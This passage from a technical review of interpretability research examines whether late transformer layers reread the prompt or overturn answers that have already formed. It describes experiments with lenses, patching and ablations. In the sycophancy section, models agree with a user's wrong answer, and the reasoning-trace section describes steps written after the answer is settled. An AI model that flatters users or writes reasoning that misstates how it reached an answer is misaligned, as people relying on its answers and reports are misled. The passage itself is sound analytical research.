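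Heads that lower a candidate's score give clearer evidence that late layers go back to the prompt. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-understood example, a head in the second-to-last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. When the prompt is "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" in the prompt and lowering its score, which makes the model more likely to output "war".

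This counts as going back to the prompt because what the head attends to depends on a prediction that has already formed. To test how much of the head's effect comes from this behavior, McDougall and colleagues kept only its attention to words that the model was strongly predicting and its lowering of those words' scores. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output over a large sample of web text.

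Larger models seem to do something similar when they write lists. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only the lists with three correct answers. After the model has written "Beijing" in a list of Chinese cities, its MLPs still promote "Beijing" along with "Shanghai" and "Guangzhou". From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier "Beijing" lowers that word's score, and the MLPs lower it further.

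The scores come from the logit lens, which is more reliable at this depth than in early layers. Yan and Jia also added noise to the earlier answers, then restored the model's normal attention outputs one part at a time. The probability of the right next answer recovered most when they restored attention at the last position, in the middle layers and again in the last ones. The recovery in the last layers is evidence that late attention has a real effect. In another experiment, they blocked the last position from reading earlier answers in all layers at once, and measured the change in the MLPs' scores rather than whether the model repeated itself. The experiments therefore don't show how often the model would get a list wrong if only the late layers couldn't read the earlier answers.

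A model can also avoid repetition without suppressing anything. In the picture task, Gandikota and colleagues sometimes asked for the letters inside every heart. The model's state at the comma after each answer marks how far along the strip the list has got. They copied this state at layer 20 into a run that had not yet written any letters. In 91% of cases, the model skipped its first answer and gave the next one. Here the model uses its earlier answers to choose the next location before it fetches a letter.

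A late fall in a rival answer's score isn't necessarily due to attention either. In the study of sooner and later payments, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that attention mattered most in layers 21, 24, 26 and 30 of 36. It mainly raised the right answer's score and barely lowered the rival's, so something else must cause the suppression they saw in late layers. Layers 26 and 30 come after the depth where copying the whole state had nearly its full effect. They could be rereading the prompt, but the experiment doesn't show which tokens they read or whether the choice would change without them.

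Suppression also complicates the decisive test, because other parts of a model can compensate for a blocked one. In one task, GPT-2 Small reads that John and Mary went shopping and that Mary gave someone a bottle of milk, and it has to name the recipient. Three heads copy "John" from earlier in the sentence. When McDougall and colleagues removed those heads, later heads made up for part of the loss. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this compensation, because they had less copying to suppress. So even if the output stays the same when a reading is blocked, it may have depended on that reading in the normal run.

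### Attend first, consolidate later

The main evidence against late layers going back to the prompt comes from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, who argue that models first gather information from earlier tokens and then process it mostly at the last position. They tested capitals of countries, single-digit sums, questions about a paragraph (the SQuAD benchmark) and summaries of news articles. All the models had 6 or 7 billion parameters. They used Llemma-7B, a model specialised in maths, for the sums.

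Their interventions freeze the earlier tokens' states at some layer, replace those states with noise at that layer, or skip attention from that layer up. The table gives the layer from which each intervention left performance about normal.

| Task and model | Freeze | Noise | Skip attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three 32-layer models | about 15 | about 20–25 | about 20–25 |
| Paragraph questions, Llama2-7B | 18–20 | 25–27 | 27 |
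| Paragraph questions, Yi-6B | 25 | never fully | never fully |
| Paragraph questions, Mistral-7B | 30 | never fully | never fully |
| Single-digit sums, Llemma-7B | 16 | top 10% of layers | chance accuracy throughout |

The freezing results don't show whether late layers reread the prompt, because a frozen prompt remains readable. Only noise and skipping remove its content, and these hurt performance unless they started at much later layers than freezing, and in some cases even then. On the news summaries, noise substantially lowered the scores of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, although freezing the top 30% of layers did not lower Llama2-7B's scores.

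Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found further evidence in a question about capitals by replacing the model's state at "Italy" with its state at "France" from another prompt. Swapping the states in lower layers changed the answer to "Paris", but when they were swapped in the top third of layers, the answer stayed "Rome". Zahedi and colleagues later saw the same loss of influence in Gemma after layer 21 of 34.

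The sums are harder to interpret. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that Llemma needs attention in every layer because every number matters to the result. But every number also matters in Yan's sums, and Llama-3-8B needed no attention above layer 17. Llemma's own results also count against the explanation. Noise did no harm in the top tenth of the layers, so Llemma didn't need the content of earlier tokens there. The harm from skipping attention in those layers must have come from removing something else, possibly what the last position reads from itself. The noise results are better evidence that Llemma reads its sums late, since accuracy improved only gradually as the noise moved to higher layers. Llemma may also have been easy to disrupt, because its accuracy was only about 80% on two numbers and 50% on three.

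Newer studies show the same contrast between freezing a prompt and losing access to it. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) saves computing time by skipping roughly the top third of the layers for every prompt token except the last. In those layers, the model still computes what attention needs from each token's unfinished state, so the prompt stays readable, as in freezing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks fell only from 70.2 to 68.5. The benchmarks included long-document questions, where the answer depends on text far back in the prompt.

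*Probe and Skip* (2026) compares two ways of switching off attention in the deep layers, also with long prompts. Switching it off for every token except the last had little effect on accuracy, but switching it off for the last token too reduced accuracy significantly. The two methods differ only in whether the last token can still gather information from the others, so this is good evidence that late reading matters in such tasks. It doesn't show whether the deep layers are reading that information for the first time or rereading it.

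Other tests show late layers reading little from the prompt. Csordás and colleagues replaced the state of one prompt token at a time with an uninformative average in Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic example, every token mattered until about the middle of the stack and hardly at all after that. The result was less clear for a two-step factual question, but replacing a token's state in the second half again had little effect. These are individual examples, and erasing one token can miss information that its neighbours also carry. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that disabling attention in the last layers did not interfere with negation.

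### Recalled facts and copied words

Most of the disagreement disappears when we arrange the results by task:

| Task | Model | Where reading earlier text still matters | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | Llama-3-8B | up to layer 17 of 32 | 53% |
| Capitals | Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B | up to about layers 20–25 of 32 | 63–78% |
| Beliefs in a story | Llama-3-70B | up to layers 52–56 of 80 | 65–70% |
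| Answer in a paragraph | Llama2-7B | up to layers 25–27 of 32 | 78–84% |
| Letter in a picture | Qwen3-VL-8B | up to about layer 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Avoiding a repeated answer | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | from about layer 28 of 32 | 88% and above |
| Name in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | into the last group of layers | close to 100% |

The amount of computation left after the model reads from the prompt may explain much of this order. To add numbers, a model has to read them early enough to leave layers for the calculation. To recall a capital, it has to read the country's name early enough to leave layers for finding the city. A copied name needs almost no further processing, so the model can fetch it in a late layer. Suppression has to come late because a head can't look for a predicted word before the model has predicted it.

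This explanation is plausible but untested, and the comparison mixes different models and interventions. Llemma's sums don't fit this explanation well, since noise affected them until almost the last layer. The belief stories also require the model to copy a word, but it fetches that word at about the same relative depth at which the models in the capitals task stop needing the country.

The results still explain how both sides can be right about late layers. Blocking access to the prompt in the top third of the layers often doesn't change the answer when a model is recalling a fact, but it may when the model is copying from the prompt, because the model may not have read the answer by then. Most late reading in copying tasks is therefore better described as finishing the first reading than as checking an answer.

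The last group of layers in Qwen3-8B is the best place to look for an exception. An experimenter could take two prompts with different names and copy the last position's state from the first to the second near layer 24, between the two groups of layers. The prompts would need their names in different places, and a third name as a decoy, so that copying a pointer would give a different output from copying the answer. If the model then output the first prompt's name, the name would already be settled at that layer. Blocking the upper layers from reading the prompt in a normal run would then show whether they reread it. If the model did not output the first prompt's name, the last group would still be supplying part of the answer for the first time.

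## Can late layers overturn an answer that has already formed?

In copy suppression, a late attention head lowers the probability of a word that earlier layers were predicting. Late layers could do the same to a correct answer. The best evidence that they sometimes do comes from prompts with misleading examples.

### Copying false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models of up to 20 billion parameters text-classification tasks from 14 datasets, such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved examples and then a new case. In the misleading prompts, the examples gave every class a consistent wrong label. For example, all positive reviews might be labelled "Negative".

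GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 examples with wrong labels than after 40 with right ones. On datasets with more than two labels, it chose the particular wrong label that fitted the wrongly labelled examples about twice as often as it did without any examples, so it was following their pattern rather than choosing labels at random out of confusion.

In the lower layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy for prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong ones. Above the "critical layers", accuracy rose with right labels and fell with wrong ones. This split came between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J on all but two datasets, at layer 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, and at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. On all 14 datasets, when the prompts had wrong labels, reading Llama-2-7B's answer at layer 19 gave better accuracy than running the whole model.

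To find the cause, the experimenters set the output of late attention, late MLPs or both to zero. "Late" here means above layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. Average accuracy on misleading prompts was:

| Model | Full model | No late attention | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
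| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In GPT-J, removing late attention recovered as much accuracy as removing the entire late layers, while removing late MLPs recovered almost none. The gain was smaller in GPT2-XL, and GPT-NeoX showed no clear change. The causal evidence therefore comes mainly from GPT-J, although the split in the readouts appeared in all 11 models.

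Halawi and colleagues suspected heads that look for earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. In a toy task, the new word might be "beet", and the earlier examples might give "tomato" and "garlic" the false label "sport". A head of this kind would attend to "sport" and raise its score. The experimenters rated each head by

score = A(same) − A(other) / (number of labels − 1)

A(same) is the head's total attention to the labels of examples in the same class as the new case, and A(other) is its total attention to the remaining labels. If the classes are equally common, a head that attends evenly to all labels scores zero.

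These scores were low in the lower layers and rose around the critical layers. Removing GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples. It lowered accuracy only slightly when the examples were right, and removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The experimenters had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the heads probably do similar work in many tasks. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed just 15% of the gap on average, and on some datasets the gap grew.

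This experiment shows three things that other studies usually report separately: the right answer can be read out at an intermediate layer, late heads attend to earlier text, and the information they take from it changes the output. GPT-J's accuracy falls from 47.7% at layer 16 to 37.4% at the final layer, so on at least 10 of every 100 misleading prompts, the right label was ahead at layer 16 and lost its lead later.

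The experiment's only evidence that the answer was settled at layer 16 is the readout. For short answers, patching usually starts to switch the output at about two-thirds of the depth, while GPT-J's split comes halfway up, so some of the late heads may be reading the false labels for the first time. By layer 16, the false labels had also already lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with correct examples.

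The late change is also not clearly a mistake, since a model that follows 40 consistent examples is arguably following the prompt correctly. When the experimenters replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one sentiment dataset, early readouts after wrong examples were no better than chance. This suggests that the early answer comes from the ordinary meaning of the labels, and that the late heads bring in the pattern of the prompt.

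### Telling a reversal from a lens error

The answer a lens ranks first can change while the model's answer stays the same, as in the invented example of the quarter turn. The late switch to unusual answer labels, and the turn in the true-false direction when the model lies, may not be reversals either.

A real reversal should therefore also appear under a second lens. The tuned lens is a demanding test because it can show the final answer at layers where the model has not yet computed it. An early answer that still ranks first under the tuned lens is strong evidence of a reversal, but one that disappears may still have been real.

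An apparent reversal should also be tested by intervention. If late layers replace answer A with answer B, removing the parts responsible should make the model output A, while removing random parts of the same size should not. Removing the responsible parts should also leave performance on ordinary prompts intact.

The false-label result passes both tests reasonably well. Halawi and colleagues note that the developers of the tuned lens repeated the experiment with it and found the same pattern in further models, including BLOOM-560M. This matters because the logit lens works poorly on BLOOM. Removing late attention in GPT-J gives even better evidence, because the 47.6% accuracy was measured on the modified model's actual output, without a lens.

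Late layers may also correct wrong answers. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) uses 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the right answer, such as a negation. At each layer, it compares the answer margins of the two prompts, a and b:

D(l) = margin(a, l) − margin(b, l)

The subtraction cancels any preference for one answer that both prompts share. D often moves in the wrong direction in the middle layers before late layers give it the right sign, a pattern the paper calls a "wrong-dip". A real dip is plausible, because heads around layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B promote words associated with a negated term. But if the state is rotated so that the logit lens gives both margins the wrong sign, D has the wrong sign too, because the subtraction doesn't correct for rotation.

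### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) report in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that models lose the right answer in late layers on a much simpler task, counting how often a letter occurs in a word. They tested Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while Llama gave the three answers about equally often.

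Yet linear probes could recover the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including for words absent from their training data. Accuracy was lower at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B it stayed below 80% there, so some of the information was already missing before late layers could suppress it.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on prompts that the models got wrong, and tracked the gap

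gap = P(the model's answer) − P(the right count)

In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 percentage points of suppression to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 to attention in the last layer and 8 to the last MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounts for nearly all of the suppression, about 7.5 points. They conclude that these components override a correct answer the model has already computed.

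The gap can't show that late layers overturn an answer that has already formed, because the choice of prompts guarantees that it ends above zero. It also starts near zero if the lens gives every number a low probability in the lower layers. Suppose the right count is 2, and the probability of "1" rises from zero to 60% while that of "2" rises from zero to 30%. The gap grows by 30 percentage points, even though the right count only gained probability and was never more likely than "1".

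Something like this may have happened, judging by the reported numbers. Datta and colleagues also write that Qwen's final layer raises the probability of its usual answer by about 30 points. If the gap between that answer and the right count grows by only 17 points in that layer, the right count must have gained about 13.

Datta and colleagues' patching experiment offers some support for suppression. They corrupted the word or letter in a prompt, then restored the original output of one attention head at a time. Restoring one late head in Qwen2.5-3B lowered the correct count's margin by 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs. The paper places this head in the final layer but numbers it layer 32, although the model has 36 layers. They did not remove the suppressing components to see whether the model would then count correctly. The study is good evidence that models represent letter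 counts they fail to use, but it only weakly supports the claim that a correct count was ahead and then lost.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A user's opinion might work like a false label and draw late layers towards a wrong answer in the prompt. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice academic questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Claims of expertise made almost no difference, but "I believe" produced an average of 13.6 percentage points more agreement than "They believe".

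To follow the answer through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used the logit lens to score each option x from its logit:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The highest and lowest are taken over the four options, so the leading option always scores 1. In the first 10 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear advantage, with or without the opinion. The two conditions diverged at layers 16 to 19, where the right answer pulled ahead without the opinion and the user's answer pulled ahead with it.

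Wang and colleagues observe that the right answer never gains a strong lead when the user has stated an opinion, and conclude that the opinion prevents the usual preference from forming. So, despite the paper's title, the opinion does not overturn an answer that has already formed. Aravindan and Kejriwal found that Llama's answer letters first become reasonably readable at layer 18, so the "turning point" at layer 19 is roughly where any answer would appear, and the opinion has already had its effect by then.

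The paper describes a second stage, in which the full vocabulary readouts for the two conditions diverge sharply in the last layers. But two nearly flat distributions can't differ much, even if they favour different answers. The divergence will grow as both concentrate on a few tokens, whether or not the model changes the answer.

The patching experiment doesn't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues swapped states between runs with and without the opinion, which reduced or induced agreement as expected, but they did so at Llama's last layer, 32, and at layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. A patch that late is almost certain to work, wherever the model formed its answer. Patching near layer 16, or blocking late layers' attention to the opinion, would have been more informative.

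Results from factual questions may also not apply to other kinds of agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares agreement on facts with agreement on matters of opinion and finds that Gemma-3-12B-IT represents the two in a fairly unified way, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents them more separately.

### The case for irrevocable commitment

The opposite view is that a model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it. Jacopin (2026) calls this pattern prolepsis in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis*. The evidence comes from two small base models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers).

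In one experiment, Jacopin gave a model an unfinished four-line poem whose third line ends in "about", so the model should end the fourth with a rhyme such as "out" or "shout". He used a cross-layer transcoder, a trained tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken. At one token position at a time, he weakened the features for this rhyme and added one for "around". The probability of "around" rose to 0.46 when he did this at the last position, but stayed near 0.00000005 when he did it at any other.

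Jacopin first presented this as a replication of Anthropic researchers' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku selected its rhyme at the line break, many words before producing it. His revised version corrects this. In the small models, the intervention works at the final token of the prompt, which he now calls the commitment site, and has no effect at the line break.

The correction considerably weakens the case for early commitment. A feature added at the last position can raise a word's score directly, even if the model has not planned that word. Some of the strongest effects came from features added in Gemma's last layer, where a spike at the last token is unavoidable.

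In a second experiment, on factual prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, Jacopin replaced the states at the subject's tokens with states from a prompt about a different subject, four layers at a time. This changed 22.5% of predictions in the first four layers and none of 596 in the last four. He concludes that the fact is irrevocable by layer 12. But like the handoffs in Gemma-3-4B, this shows only that the subject's tokens stop affecting the prediction. It doesn't test whether late layers can change the answer at the last position.

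In the most direct test of whether late layers can reverse an answer, Jacopin added a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 of Gemma, at up to twice the strength of the original intervention. The output did not change to the other word, which is evidence that the answer resists late changes. Jacopin also reports that attention in a key head at layer 21 did not change, but the intervention could not have affected it because layers 23 to 25 run after layer 21.

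Other evidence suggests that formed answers resist small disturbances. When Jacopin pushed a residual-stream state from France towards Germany by less than about 1.2 times the usual difference between them, the next one or two layers removed most of the push. Stronger pushes changed "Paris" to "Berlin". A late layer could therefore overturn a formed answer, but it would have to write a large enough change in the right direction.

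Two of Jacopin's own observations suggest that late layers sometimes overturn an answer that has already formed. In Llama, rhyme words appear in the logit lens at layers 11 to 14 and disappear by layer 15. In Gemma, skipping the last two layers raised the number of rhyming couplets from 2 in 10 to 8 in 10, so those layers may have been suppressing rhymes, though ten couplets are too few for a firm conclusion. Jacopin interprets Llama's lost rhymes as a search that never reached commitment, perhaps because the model has too few layers. But if any answer that disappears counts as never committed, no experiment could show that a commitment was reversed.

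He also accepts that irrevocability may not be caused by special heads and may instead be a general property of residual streams, in which later layers tend to refine a strong preference. This form of the claim seems more useful, because it predicts that reversals will be uncommon when one answer has a large early lead but doesn't require them to be impossible.

### How often do answers move late?

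Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured how often multiple-choice answers keep moving in the upper layers. Three instruction-tuned models answered the same 3,000 academic questions, which gave 9,000 trajectories. At each layer, Rana computed the margin of the right option over the strongest wrong one and described it with three quantities:

- State is the margin itself, which is positive when the right option leads.
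- Motion is the change in the margin from one layer to the next.
- Boundary distance is the margin's absolute value, so a small value means that a small change could flip the lead.

Rana then labelled each trajectory as stable or unstable. The settings published with the code (gut-puncture, in *Shape of Wisdom*) require a margin of at least 0.3 in either direction over the last eight layers. The shares were:

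| Model | Right, stable | Right, unstable | Wrong, stable | Wrong, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 53.9% | 15.9% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.9% | 28.7% | 13.9% | 24.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 11.1% | 43.7% | 6.8% | 38.4% |
| All three | 19.0% | 42.1% | 12.2% | 26.7% |

More than two-thirds of the trajectories were unstable, and unstable trajectories that ended with the right answer were the largest group. Stability did not predict accuracy overall, since about 61% of both stable and unstable trajectories ended with the right answer. In Qwen, however, stable answers were wrong more often than right.

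The unstable share, about two-thirds of the answers, is best read as a rough upper limit on late crossings between right and wrong. A margin of 0.3 corresponds to odds of only about 57 to 43 between two options, so a trajectory can fail the rule without any change of leader. An answer that first becomes readable in the last eight layers also counts as unstable, although there was no earlier answer to overturn. The measure can miss a change from one wrong option to another, because the margin stays negative and the trajectory may count as stable.

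Rana also estimated what drives the late changes by replacing the attention or MLP contributions recorded in layers 20 to 27 of trajectories that ended badly with those from stable, correct trajectories. The recalculated final margin rose by an average of 4.74 with the new MLP contributions and 1.18 with the new attention contributions. This is only limited evidence that late changes come mostly from processing at the last position rather than from reading the prompt again, because the calculation adds up stored numbers without rerunning the model. In a real run, the MLPs would respond to whatever attention had brought in.

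Rana's later work on short factual questions suggests that many wrong answers are already wrong when they first form. In four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, last-position states began to cluster by answer at a particular layer, and states leading to wrong answers clustered in the same way. In the cases the study calls near misses, the right answer often already ranked second at that layer, behind the answer the model went on to give.

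### Sharpening without a reversal

Most changes in the late layers probably don't overturn the answer. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, divide a model's layers into four overlapping stages. Early layers join word fragments and nearby words into larger units. Middle layers then build features of the text, such as which sense of a word is meant. From about the midpoint, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers sharpen the choice among them.

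The account is based partly on experiments that delete or swap layers. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring pairs in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the top token. Changing the first layer severely damaged every model's performance, and some models were also very sensitive to a swap of the last two layers. Belrose and colleagues found that deleting any layer but the first barely raised perplexity, but perplexity was averaged over ordinary text and can hide changes to a small share of tokens.

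The deletion results make it unlikely that a single middle layer routinely overturns answers, since deleting such a layer would change many top predictions. They don't rule out reversals by several layers together. In GPT-J, for example, the heads that copy false labels are spread over the upper layers, and ordinary text rarely contains 40 false labels for them to copy.

For the last two stages, Lad and colleagues counted MLP neurons by their effect on the vocabulary. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers, where the readout also becomes more concentrated. The researchers also ran blocks of five layers twice, and repeating blocks in the upper half made the output more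 concentrated than in the normal model.

An invented example shows how this differs from a reversal. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 3 and 1, and the last layers double all three scores. The top token's probability rises from 71% to 88%, and the order stays the same. Lowering only the other two scores would have a similar effect. The top token changes only if the layers mainly suppress that token, as when GPT-2 Small replaces "love" with "war".

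Sharpening could also explain much of the letter-counting result. If "1" already leads slightly in Qwen before the last two layers, sharpening will widen the gap between "1" and the right count, and the lens will show a burst of apparent suppression at the end. To distinguish this from a reversal, an experimenter would have to find prompts on which the right count leads before those layers, then check whether the model outputs the right count when those layers' contributions are removed.

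## Does settling one token settle the whole response?

Most of the layers reported so far were measured at the last position of the prompt, just before the model produces the first token of its response. A 200-token response takes 200 passes through the model, so these measurements cover only the first pass.

In every later pass, attention can still use the whole prompt as well as the response so far. Software usually stores the vectors that attention needs in the KV cache, which saves time but adds no information. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026), six models each generated 30 tokens with the cache, then generated the same 30 tokens without it by recomputing the whole text at every step.

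The prompt can affect the 50th word of a response even if the first pass computed nothing about it, because the model can read the prompt again when it generates that word.

The first token often predicts the rest of the response poorly. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the answers they then wrote, and found large mismatches. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to start their solutions with each of the 20 most likely first tokens. On school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet it solved about as many problems when it had to start with another. For the base model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the 20th.

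### Scoring an answer before the model writes it

Zhang and colleagues, who measure commitment in time instead of depth, score a fixed set of answers at every point in a response. The score of a possible continuation y is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

S(y) = Σ log p(next token of y | text so far, earlier tokens of y)

If an answer can be worded in several ways, they add up the probabilities of the wordings before taking the logarithm. For a yes/no question, they track the preference δ = S(yes) − S(no).

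Suppose a model, halfway through its working, gives "Verdict: yes" a probability of 0.02 and "Verdict: no" a probability of 0.005. Then δ is log 4, or about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% preference for "yes". The other 97.5% of the probability, most of which presumably goes to continuing the working, doesn't affect δ.

The lead is the number of tokens between the commitment time and the point where a simple text parser can first extract the answer. In the main task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even. It filled in a template with two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and finally the verdict. Another task asked whether one sum was larger than another. Each result comes from 64 or 96 responses:

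| Task | Answer appears at token | Mean lead | Mean lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, standard prompt | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, reworded prompt | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The rerun controlled the response format more tightly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference settles before the answer is visible, but how long before depends on the template.

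The even-or-odd results are weaker evidence than they look. The template has the model write "even" or "odd" on the line before the verdict, so a reader can see the answer before the parser can extract it. A lead of four tokens may be little more than the distance from that word to the verdict. The leads in the main run are longer, but their medians are only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads raises the averages.

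The comparison task gives better evidence of early commitment, since the preference settled about five tokens into the response on average. A model can often guess which sum is larger from the size of the numbers, but a rough estimate doesn't help it tell odd from even. Eight of the ten wrong answers in the main run had settled before the model wrote them, so early commitment did not guarantee a correct answer.

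Before settling, the preference often switched sides, about four times per response with the standard even-or-odd prompt and nearly seven times with the reworded one. This makes commitment hard to detect while the model is still writing. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops once δ exceeds 2 in either direction (a preference of at least 88% for one answer) and has favoured the same answer for three tokens. On the even-or-odd tasks, the rule stopped almost immediately and matched the eventual answer only 51 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. On the comparison task, it was right 95% of the time. Rules tuned on other responses did much better on even-or-odd questions in the stricter rerun, but they stopped only after the model had completed most of the template.

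The study also found that linear readouts recovered δ from the current position's state best at layers 20 to 23 of 36. A readout trained and tested on the same reworded prompt had a correlation of 0.95 with δ, but one trained on the other even-or-odd prompts and tested on that prompt reached only 0.44. Pushing the state at layer 24 along the readout's direction moved δ by at most 0.12 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and changed none of the generated answers. The readout can therefore track the preference, but pushes of that size don't let experimenters control it.

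### Letting the model finish

δ measures what the model would answer if it had to stop now. One can also ask what it will answer if it continues. Continuing with the likeliest token each time can't show this, because it just reproduces the response already written, whether or not the model had settled early. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, instead sampled many continuations from each point and recorded how often they ended in each answer.

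They did this for 100 multiple-choice questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and with a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The mix of final answers mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly as the response went on, but it changed abruptly at a few "forking points", sometimes after a single token. Such a token can settle much of the response, but it may come well after the end of the prompt.

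Many apparent forks are sampling noise. If half of all continuations would end in "A", the share measured from 20 samples has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and with 200 samples it is 3.5 points. Bigelow and colleagues found that the noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as expected. Their evidence for a few real forks is good, but it covers only short responses from two 8-billion-parameter models.

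### Layers within a reasoning trace

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines commitment across both layers and reasoning steps. The researchers split the written reasoning of nine models into steps and, at the end of each step, applied the logit lens to every second layer. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average.

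In 58% of the mismatches, the probability barely changed from one step to the next. The paper calls these "confabulated steps" and interprets them as text the model writes after settling on an answer. But a step also fits the definition if the answer is already in the text and the lens shows a low, unchanging probability. About 85% of the confabulated steps came from responses where the lens signal did not appear at least two steps before the written answer, so the interpretation may fit only a minority of them.

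A low probability for the answer also doesn't show that the model is undecided, because the logit lens estimates the next token, and a new step rarely starts with the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 while the lens gave "16" a probability of zero. The probability jumped to one only at the step that stated the result.

The better evidence comes from replacing the text of a step with text from another response. Replacing a step flagged as confabulated changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing another step in the same response lowered it by about 2 points. The flagged steps seem to matter less than others, but the difference is small, though on one logic benchmark replacing the flagged steps lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points.

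The answer's probability was close to chance in the early layers and often rose sharply near the top. In Llama-3.1-8B, more than 80% of the rise usually came in roughly the last four of 32 layers. The timing of this rise is a poor estimate of when the answer settles, because a steadily growing margin can produce a late jump in probability, and late layers also sharpen existing preferences.

To test whether the signal affects the output, Li and colleagues changed the state at the final token along the answer token's unembedding direction d, scaled to length one:

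h′ = h − α(h · d)d

With α = 1, this removes the component along d. They also used values of 3, 5 and 10, and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Since h′ · d = (1 − α)(h · d), a value of 10 leaves a component nine times as large as the original and pointing the other way. The results therefore include strong pushes as well as removals. The table shows how often the final answer switched between right and wrong, by the depth of the intervention:

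| Model and benchmark | Questions | 50% depth | 75% | 86% | 93–97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 60 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1-distilled 7B, ProsQA | 60 | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 20 | 25% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| R1-distilled 32B, MATH-500 | 20 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| R1-distilled 32B, ProsQA | 20 | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |

MATH-500 contains competition maths problems, and ProsQA tests whether models can find a path through a set of made-up categories. The R1-distilled models are Qwen2.5 models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

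The 55% result represents 11 questions. The model normally answers 98% of ProsQA questions correctly, so nearly all of those switches must have been from right to wrong. General damage to the text would also cause such switches. In one output, the model began normally and then kept repeating a fragment of the answer word. Li and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, so the experiment shows that the output is sensitive to this intervention but not how much of the effect is specific to the answer.

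Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning training makes larger models resolve their answers later in the stack. The ProsQA results for the distilled models fit this, since the largest effect is at 50% depth in the 7B model and 86% in the 32B model. The maths results contradict a general rule, because the largest effect is at 50% depth in both 32B models and at 86% in the ordinary 7B model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern depends on the task.

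### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

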